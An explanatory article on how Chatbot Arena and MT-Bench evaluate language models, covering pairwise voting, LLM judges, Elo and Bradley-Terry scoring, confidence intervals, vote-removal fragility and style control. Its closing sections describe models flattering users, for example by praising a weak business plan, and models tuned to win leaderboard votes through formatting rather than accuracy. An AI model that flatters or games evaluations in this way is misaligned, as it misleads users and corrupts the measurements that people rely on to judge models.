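# Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench: ranking language models by human votes and by automated judges

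## Two ways to evaluate open-ended answers

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are two methods of comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what a person types. A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, introduced both methods in 2023. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models by having visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, and a language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4, grades other models' answers. Researchers call a model in that role an LLM (large language model) judge.

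### Answers without a key

Many tests of language models come with an answer key. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, has one right letter per question, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has one right number per problem. A short program can mark thousands of such answers. Nobody can write a key for a request to draft a travel blog post about Hawaii, because two excellent posts may have hardly a sentence in common. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, fail for the same reason. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rejected them on that basis in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench.

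The researchers also argued that tests with an answer key missed differences that chatbot users noticed at once. Their main example was a pair of related models. LLaMA-13B was a base model, trained only to continue text, and Vicuna-13B was the same model after the researchers had trained it further on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. In one example, both models correctly answered an MMLU question by saying that the money supply increases if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated the phrase about the money supply with small variations, while Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. MMLU scores only the multiple-choice answer, so it gives the two models equal credit.

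The scores show the same thing on a larger scale. The extra training raised the 13B model from 47.0 to 52.1 on MMLU and from 2.61 to 6.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The difference between the two measures is clearer in a smaller version, Vicuna-7B. Training on just 3,000 selected conversations raised it from 35.2 to 37.3 on MMLU and from 2.74 to 5.95 on MT-Bench. Training on the full collection, about 77 times as much text, raised its MMLU score to 47.1 but barely changed its MT-Bench score, which was 6.00. Apparently, a small amount of good dialogue teaches a model how to answer, but improving its score on a test of knowledge takes far more text.

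GPT-4 wrote the replies in the 3,000 selected conversations and also awarded the MT-Bench scores, so part of the jump may reflect a bias toward its own style. But human votes also place Vicuna-13B above LLaMA-13B. In the ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, they stand 393rd and 426th out of 427 models.

### One battle on Arena

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor can type any prompt, since the site supplies no questions of its own. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the platform's methods, includes some of these prompts. One person wanted a version of Hangman that draws a snowman, another wanted ideas for things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, and a third asked which of two films came out first.

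The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either answer (a decisive vote), call a "tie", or declare that "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the names after the vote and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), then draws new models for the next response.

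Anonymity matters because a visitor who knows which company's model wrote an answer may vote for the company. Arena therefore ranks models using only votes cast before the names appear, according to its *FAQ*. The ranking also excludes votes from a mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves. A model can still reveal its identity in conversation, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out exchanges that mentioned the name of a model or its maker.

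Arena asks voters for a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, instead of a mark out of ten. Its voters are strangers with no shared idea of what a seven means, and Chiang and colleagues saw little hope of holding them all to one standard. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but each vote compares only two models, so Arena has to combine many votes statistically to get a ranking. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it lists a model only after collecting at least 1,000 votes.

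In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that, unlike the older battles, these start partway through a conversation and only decisive votes count. The prompts also tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. Arena's ranking now combines votes from people who came to compare models with votes from people who came to get something done.

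### One item from MT-Bench

The "MT" in MT-Bench stands for "multi-turn", because every question has a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information out of a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They aimed to cover common uses of a chatbot with questions hard enough to tell models apart.

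In one writing item, the tested model writes a travel post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. This tests whether the model can work from its own earlier text while following an arbitrary constraint. GPT-4 then receives the conversation, along with a standing instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. It writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. This is single-answer grading, in which the judge sees only one model's answer. GPT-4 rates each of the two turns separately, and a model's MT-Bench score is the average of all 160 ratings.

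GPT-4 can also make pairwise comparisons, reading two models' conversations and choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Zheng and colleagues tried both methods and describe a trade-off. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair soon takes a large number of judgments. Single ratings require far fewer, but they may miss small differences between two good answers, and they are likely to change more than comparisons do if another model serves as judge.

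Small changes in how the conversations were presented affected the judge's verdicts. At first the researchers gave GPT-4 the two turns in separate prompts. In one test, the user asked for five artworks to adapt for children, then for a concrete plan for the second. One model correctly planned the second item on its own list, a painting by Dalí. GPT-4 mistakenly checked that plan against the second item on the other model's list, the *Mona Lisa*, and ruled against the correct answer. Showing GPT-4 both complete conversations greatly reduced such errors.

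Some MT-Bench questions have a right answer. One mathematics item gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. The follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) = 0, so a model that answered the first part correctly already has a solution, x = 2. GPT-4, acting as the judge, sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve by itself, so the researchers added a reference answer to its prompt for questions like this.

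The main reason for using a machine judge was the cost of human grading. Zheng and colleagues also had 58 people, most of them graduate students, grade MT-Bench answers, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. At that rate, comparing every pair of six models once on each of the 80 questions would take 1,200 judgments and cost $1,200. Twenty models would need 15,200 judgments. Arena avoids this cost by offering free access to the models and relying on visitors to vote.

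### Where the two instruments stand

Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by their questions and by their standard for judging answers. A static benchmark reuses a fixed set of questions, while a live one keeps adding new ones. The standard is either ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, or preference.

| | Ground truth | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Static questions | MMLU, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
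| Live questions | Programming contests such as Codeforces | Arena |

Static tests with answer keys are the most common kind of benchmark, partly because they cost little to run and anyone can repeat them. But questions that stay the same for years can end up in the text that models learn from, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. MT-Bench and MMLU both have this weakness. Arena is much less exposed to it, but does not give every model the same questions, as MT-Bench does with its set of 80. Each Arena prompt goes to only two models, so a model's record depends partly on what its visitors happened to ask.

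The table groups GPT-4's verdicts with human votes under preference because Chiang and colleagues treat them as an approximation of what people would prefer. MT-Bench and Arena therefore differ in both where the questions come from and who judges the answers, and either difference could explain why their results for a model disagree. To vary only the questions, Chiang and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the judge but replaced MT-Bench's questions with challenging prompts from Arena's visitors. The gap between companies' closed models and the strongest open ones, whose weights anyone can download, was wider than on MT-Bench, presumably because of the questions.

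Arena has grown enormously since its launch. LMSYS, the research collective that ran the site, reported 4,700 valid votes about a week after it opened (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). By January 2024 there were some 240,000 votes on about 50 models. LMSYS then moved the platform to its own website to give it more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and it became known as LMArena. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM". It is now a company, with separate rankings for images, video, web development and other uses. Angelopoulos, its chief executive, put the total across the whole platform at more than 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months*, a note of thanks he wrote in mid-2026. The text ranking, the direct descendant of the original, had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper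 that makes many criticisms of Arena, still describes it as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models.

MT-Bench has aged much faster. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in the paper that introduced the test, which left later models only about one point of room to improve, and the benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Its method has spread widely. AlpacaEval, another benchmark from 2023, also uses a model to approximate human judgment, and Arena has adopted the technique too. One of Arena's newer rankings covers agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps by running commands on a computer. Since 12 October 2026, an LLM judge has decided whether a failed command was the agent's own mistake, replacing fixed rules that had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures.

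An LLM judge is fast and cheap, and it gives reasons, which an Arena vote does not, though the reasons are not always good. In the Federal Reserve example, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-13B's three paragraphs to LLaMA-13B's repetitions, as almost any reader would, and it praised them as accurate. But Vicuna's first paragraph says that bond purchases may raise the interest on mortgages and car loans, when they usually lower it. A person voting on Arena might well have missed this error too. Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck a sample of battles and found that ordinary voters sometimes overlooked factual errors. An LLM judge should therefore be compared with real voters, who are often in a hurry and don't have to check anything.

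## What an Arena score means

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The scores work much like chess ratings. A single score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two scores is an estimate of how often voters would prefer one model to the other. A seven-point lead is tiny, equivalent to winning about 51 battles out of 100.

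### Elo ratings and the order of games

Chatbot Arena first scored models with the Elo system, which chess organisations have used for over 60 years. Suppose that player A has a rating of a and player B has a rating of b. The expected result for A is then:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the expected result is 0.5 for equal players and about 0.91 for a player who is 400 points ahead. After each game, A's rating changes according to how far the actual result differed from the expected one:

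new rating = a + K × (actual result − expected result)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The organisers choose K, and a larger K makes each game change the ratings more.

The final ratings depend on the order of the battles. If models A and B both start at 1,000, with K set to 32, and A wins the first battle, A gains 16 points and leads by 1,016 to 984. Its expected result is now 0.546, so if B wins the second battle, A loses 17.5 points. A ends up three points behind, even though each model has won once, because B's win came last. Longer streaks have a much larger effect. If A wins ten battles in a row and B wins the next ten, A finishes 130 points behind. The same twenty results in the opposite order would put A 130 points ahead, giving it an expected result of 0.68 against a model with an identical record.

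Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that a score updated after every game can follow a changing player but never settles on a fixed value. A score computed from all the games at once does settle, if there is a true value to find. This second kind of score is better suited to a frozen model, meaning a version that does not change after release.

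Chatbot Arena's team had trouble choosing K because they wanted stable ratings but also wanted strong new models to rise quickly. According to Arena's account, they eventually shuffled the whole voting history 1,000 times and computed Elo ratings for each order. The resulting scores were stable, but their spread across the shuffles made them look less certain than they were.

In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. Elo updates ratings one game at a time, which LMSYS didn't need because it had every vote in one place and most of its models were frozen. The average scores and the order of the models hardly changed, but the estimates of uncertainty improved and now showed clearly that new models with few votes had less certain scores. University of Michigan researchers later found another reason to avoid Elo. Its rankings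 in their study depended heavily on the settings, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor one strength. If A has strength s and B has strength t, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s))

This is the same curve as Elo's, in different units, but Arena finds the strengths differently. It uses maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

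Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 decisive votes. If p is A's chance of winning a vote, the probability of this record is proportional to p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which is highest when p is 0.6. A's strength must therefore exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The order of the votes doesn't affect this result, because a product is the same in any order.

Now suppose that B also beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, and that no votes compare A with C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for both A over B and B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Arena can therefore place two models on the same scale even if they have never been compared directly.

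With hundreds of models, a computer has to search for the strengths that best fit the results. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. A strong model therefore gains little from beating weak models a hundred times, because it should have won nearly all of those battles. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

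Arena converts a model's strength to an Arena score by multiplying it by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant. Multiplying by this number puts scores on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The constant is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform set the constant by fixing the score of one open model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114.

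Arena has since added terms to the formula for factors other than model strength that affect votes. Style control, for example, adjusts for length and formatting. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for battles that start partway through an ordinary chat, where voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The new terms estimate both advantages from the votes so that neither counts towards a model's score.

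### Reading the leaderboard

The table converts some scores from Arena's ranking of 22 November into expected results for the leading model. A result of 53.7% means Gemini 4 Carbon would get 53.7 points from 100 battles, with half a point for each tie.

| Model | Arena score | Points behind first | Expected result for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
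| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 46 | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 62.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

The top ten models are close to interchangeable for the average Arena voter. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena recommends as a solid model at a hundredth of the price, would get more than a third of the points against the leader. A difference of 200 in Arena score is large, but the weaker model would still get about a quarter of the points.

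These percentages slightly understate the stronger model's chance of winning a decisive vote, because ties pull every expected result towards 50% and bring the models' scores closer together. Arena also publishes a ranking without ties. In mid-November, it left out about a quarter of the leading models' battles, and the gap between first and tenth place was 36 points, compared with 29 in the standard ranking. The leader had a 55.2% chance of winning a decisive vote against the tenth model and a 50.4% chance against the second, which was three points behind.

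Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,550 without ties and 1,526 with them. The model was the same in both cases, so the 24-point gap doesn't reflect a difference in quality. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) rightly warns readers not to compare scores between Arena's separate rankings.

### Intervals and ranks

Arena's scores come from a sample of votes, and other visitors with other questions would have produced slightly different scores. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If Arena repeated the whole vote collection many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

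One way to compute such an interval is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, refits the scores, and does this many times to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues compared it with the sandwich estimator, a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They chose the formula because its intervals were narrower with large amounts of data. In simulations with known strengths, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The code that LMArena later released for its rankings also uses a formula instead of the bootstrap, which helped make it more than 30 times faster.

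More votes give narrower intervals. In Arena's mid-November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. Argon's interval lies entirely within Carbon's, so the votes did not show which of the two was better.

Arena's older ranking rule accounted for this. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals were entirely above its own. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had 1,507 ± 6 points in mid-November, so its interval ended at 1,513. Only the two Gemini models had intervals that started higher, so the rule would have ranked it third, although its score was the fourth highest.

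The rule gave each model the best rank its interval allowed, which helped models with few votes most. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485 ± 10 points from 3,995 votes, and an OpenAI model had 1,485 ± 4 from 43,925. Under the old rule the Kimi model would have ranked 9th and the OpenAI model 13th, only because the Kimi model had fewer votes. In November 2025 LMArena announced that it would instead give each model a unique rank by score, along with a range from its best to its worst plausible rank. Arena computes the best rank with the old rule, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. The range was 9 to 50 for the Kimi model and 13 to 34 for the OpenAI model, which shows that the Kimi model's rank is less certain.

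Arena's rule that two models are tied if their ranges of ranks overlap is too generous, because the ranks can overlap even when the score intervals don't. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 3rd and Claude Opus 5.5 from 3rd to 10th, so the rule counts them as tied. But the bottom of Gemini's interval (1,516) is higher than the top of Claude's (1,513). Scores and intervals are therefore better than ranks for comparing two particular models.

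If each of 427 intervals has a 5% chance of missing its target, about 21 of them will miss on average. Chiang and colleagues therefore also computed wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all being right at once. A guarantee about the whole ranking strictly requires intervals of this kind.

### Choosing which models meet

A vote on two models that have already met thousands of times adds little. Chiang and colleagues therefore designed a rule, called active sampling, that favours the pairs about which a new vote would be most informative. The uncertainty about a pair's win rate shrinks with the square root of its number of votes. If d measures how much the votes for a pair vary and n is the number of votes so far, the chance of drawing that pair is proportional to:

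d / √n − d / √(n + 1)

This is how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If the votes for two pairs vary equally, but one pair has 10 votes and the other has 100, the rule would draw the first about 30 times as often.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated votes, using model strengths estimated from 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates of all the pairs to a given precision, active sampling needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800. To estimate the scores, active sampling needed 16,400 votes, only about 5% fewer than the 17,200 for random sampling, probably because a score already combines evidence from many pairs.

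Unequal sampling also gives some pairs more influence on the scores than others. To correct this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site draws its pair. A vote on a pair that the site draws twice as often counts half as much, so every pair has the same total influence.

Weighting cannot replace missing votes, however. According to Michigan Engineering, the Michigan researchers found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons, and they warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Arena partly guards against this problem. A new model needs a certain number of votes before it joins the ranking, as IT之家 notes, and its score then comes with a wide interval. Readers who look only at the rank will miss that uncertainty,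 and the model in first place in mid-November had far fewer votes than most of its rivals.

### What a single score leaves out

A language model's strength clearly varies with the prompt, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that it is the same for every prompt and every voter. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, the first result would mean a lead of almost 600 points and the second a lead of about 23. The samples are small, but no single difference in strength could come close to fitting both results, so an Arena score is an average over whatever visitors happen to ask.

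A model's strength must also stay the same over time. LMSYS at first combined the votes on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then separated them when it adopted the Bradley-Terry model. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, so the combined score had not described either version well.

The comparisons must also connect all the models. If one group of models only ever met each other, the votes could not be used to compare that group with the rest. Wins between groups must go in both directions. If a model won every battle, a higher strength would always fit the votes better, so there would be no best estimate. Arena has so many votes that these problems are unlikely, but models that were never on the site at the same time are linked only through other models. Their relative scores depend entirely on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain of opponents.

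This assumption also rules out cycles. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Real preferences can break this rule even if every voter is consistent. Imagine that a third of prompts ask for code, a third for stories and a third for facts. Model A is best at code, followed by B and then C. For stories the order is B, C, A, and for facts it is C, A, B. If the better answer always wins, A beats B on code and facts, B beats C on code and stories, and C beats A on stories and facts. The result is a game of rock-paper-scissors:

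| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 67% | 33% |
| B | 33% | – | 67% |
| C | 67% | 33% | – |

No set of scores can represent this table, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the three pairs have equal weight, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every battle. Each prediction is wrong by 17 percentage points, and collecting more votes would not reduce this error.

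The usual reply is that the score still has a clear meaning if the statistical model is wrong. Maximum likelihood finds the strengths that best fit the win rates overall, and Chiang and colleagues point out that the sandwich formula still gives valid intervals for those strengths. If every pair has equal weight, the scores also rank the models by their average win rate against all the others. In the example each model's average is 50%, so equal scores are a fair summary of overall performance, though they are useless for predicting a particular battle.

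The example also shows why the weighting matters. Suppose that A and B met in eight of every ten battles and the other two pairs in one each. Without weights, A would score almost 100 points more than B, with C halfway between them, although none of the win rates had changed.

But the average depends on which models are being compared. Suppose we add an exact copy of B to the example. A now has two opponents that it usually beats, so its average rises to 56% and it takes first place, while C's average falls to 44%, even though no model's answers have changed. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, adding a copy would not change the order. How much this affects real Arena scores depends on how strong the cycles are and which models companies submit.

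Chiang and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. It adds up the log odds along each possible chain of opponents leading to a model, then averages these sums. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, this average equals the ordinary strength. If there are cycles, the average is still well defined, but no single score can show them. The win rate between two particular models is a better measure of how they compare, if they have been compared directly often enough.

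### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested how much the top of a ranking depends on a handful of votes. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the difference between two models' scores. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted all the scores. The refit is exact, so every change of order they report is real. But the estimates can miss sets of votes that would change the order, so a ranking that passes the test may still be vulnerable.

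Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. (One passage in the paper reverses the two models' original order, but the order given here fits the votes removed.) In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to Vicuna-13B, in 43rd place, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th. A surprising result affects a Bradley-Terry score more than an expected one. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a defeat moves its score about nine times as far as a victory would. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, also classed the two votes as unusual. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested such voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

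The researchers ran the same test on other collections of votes and on two sports:

| Data | Judge | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
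| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Tennis (ATP) | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The result for Chatbot Arena mostly shows that the two models were nearly tied. Two votes can reverse only a very small lead, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings were easier to change where the scores were closer. They also searched for the votes whose removal would do the most to change the ranking, whereas losing two votes at random would almost never change it. Both models were versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released within a few months of each other, so a near tie between them is not surprising.

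The percentages also make the effect look larger than it is, because they are shares of all the votes in the ranking, including those between other models. In mid-November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon was four points ahead. By a rough calculation, removing about fifty of its wins would have erased that lead. Fifty votes are about 0.0005% of the nine million total, but more than 1% of the votes involving that model.

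For the most part, Arena's confidence intervals already show readers where there are near ties. But when Huang and colleagues tested ranks based on these intervals, they found cases where removing a small share of the votes cost a model its sole hold on first place. This may be another kind of near tie, since any rule with a cut-off has borderline cases. Still, a confidence interval measures the luck involved in sampling votes, while the removal test shows whether a result depends on a few odd ones. Both are worth running before announcing a new leader, especially as the removal test took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

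The ranking from MT-Bench's expert votes was the hardest to overturn. Putting Anthropic's Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 required removing 92 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-Bench used expert judges and carefully written questions. The experts cannot be the whole explanation, because the MT-Bench ranking from an LLM's judgments was also much harder to overturn than any ranking from Arena data. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench compared only six models, which differed widely in quality, and GPT-4 had a clear lead over the second. Better judges and questions may well have helped, but testing this would require MT-Bench's experts and Arena's voters to compare the same closely matched models.

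## What a vote measures

However many votes Arena collects, each one records only which answer a visitor preferred. It doesn't record why.

### Four reasons to prefer an answer

A visitor may prefer an answer because it is correct, useful, pleasant to read, or suited to that visitor in particular. These qualities often occur together, but an answer can have one without another. A correct proof is no use to someone who needed a rough estimate, and a charming reply may be wrong. A one-line command may suit an experienced programmer but leave a beginner stuck, so two people can vote in opposite ways on the same pair of answers without either making a mistake.

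Suppose a visitor to Arena asks whether a 9-inch round pan is the same size as the 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan in a cake recipe. One answer explains in several confident paragraphs that it is, while the other says only that the rectangular pan is nearly twice as big. The short answer is right, since the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. It is also more useful, because anyone who follows the long answer will overfill the round pan. But the long answer may be nicer to read, and it may suit a nervous beginner who wants reassurance. The visitor might vote for it because they believed it or merely because they liked the writing, and Arena would count the vote the same way.

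Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, found a real Arena battle about these two pans in which the answer that called them equal won.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often voters choose the correct answer. They took 2,773 mathematics problems with a definite answer from a public set of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. They had two language models check both answers to each problem, and kept the 2,143 problems on which the checkers agreed. Both answers were correct in 67% of these battles, and exactly one was correct in 23%. When only one was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to go wrong on fiddly calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

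Voters would pick the correct answer 74% of the time if 48% of them could tell which answer was right and the rest chose at random. So voters do care about correctness, but it affects scores less than one might expect. If a model gave the correct answer in every battle where only one answer was correct, and split all the other battles evenly with its opponent, it would win about 55.5% of these mathematics battles. That corresponds to a lead of only 38 Arena points.

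When both answers were correct, visitors still picked a winner 56% of the time. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the style of each explanation, and the two most common labels among winning answers were conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%). Apparently some voters wanted just the result and others wanted more explanation. Some votes are probably meaningless. The data include more than 1,000 prompts that consist only of a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors chose a winner in 79% of these battles, although the two replies often hardly differed.

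One remedy is to ask voters for their reasons. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where two models analyse a visitor's own data and each write a full report. Voters can tick reasons such as "More accurate", "More complete", "Better charts" or "Faster". In 2,038 votes from 779 people, voters ticked "More complete" most often, and the leading model varied with the reason ticked. These reasons are useful, but people don't always know why they prefer something, so a voter swayed by attractive charts may sincerely tick "More accurate".

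### Holding style equal

In August 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting were part of the reason. Its method, style control, adds both as variables to the Bradley-Terry model.

If p is the chance that A beats B, that model sets ln(p / (1 − p)) equal to s − t, the difference between their strengths. Style control adds four terms:

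ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − t + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headings, number of bold passages or number of lists. Each w is that feature's weight, which measures how strongly it affects votes.

To compute z for length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20 out of 1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20, but out of 60, which gives 0.33. Dividing by the sum gives a larger value to the difference between the short answers, which a reader is more likely to notice. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their weights are comparable.

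Maximum likelihood estimation again fits the strengths and weights, this time together. All models share the same weights, so every battle between answers of different lengths helps to estimate the effect of length. If models tend to win more often when they write more, the weight for length goes up, and less of a long-winded model's success counts as strength. Setting every z to zero gives the expected result for two answers with the same length and formatting. That result depends only on s and t, which become the style-controlled scores.

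Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If z is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model, the same advantage as 43 extra Arena points. The weights for formatting are small partly because long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

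The table shows how some ranks changed. Several models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for 6th moved to ranks ranging from 4th to 18th. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. The leader kept its rank, so its position did not depend on these features.

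Style control began as an option and later became the default for the text ranking. In August 2025, however, Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model, without style control, for its search ranking, because style affected votes on search answers differently and the team wanted to study this first.

Arena also tried adding emojis and tone to the formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of each model's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. With tone and emojis held equal, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7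 rose.

These adjustments can remove too much. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Adjusting for length may then also remove some of the credit for accuracy. LMSYS therefore wanted to run randomised trials, which could separate the effects of length and accuracy.

Style controls can also remove too little, because anything missing from the formula still affects the scores. A model can flatter someone by saying in calm, plain sentences that a weak business plan is excellent. This needs no extra headings or emojis, and a classifier for cheerful tone would probably miss it. False confidence is even harder to remove, because "The pans are the same size" and "The pans are different sizes" are almost identical in length, formatting and tone. If the correct answer is longer because it includes the calculation, style control even helps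 the wrong answer by discounting the extra length.

### Is a satisfied user enough?

Surge AI argues that no correction of this kind can fix Arena. It compares the platform to a medical system that picks doctors by asking internet users to vote after listening for two seconds. Arena's voters are unpaid and have no particular reason to check the answers, so Surge AI thinks they reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy. Developers then train their models to win these votes, which harms the models as well as the ranking. Surge AI's main example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for the leaderboard. When asked the time, it gave a bulleted list of options with bold text and emojis instead of simply answering.

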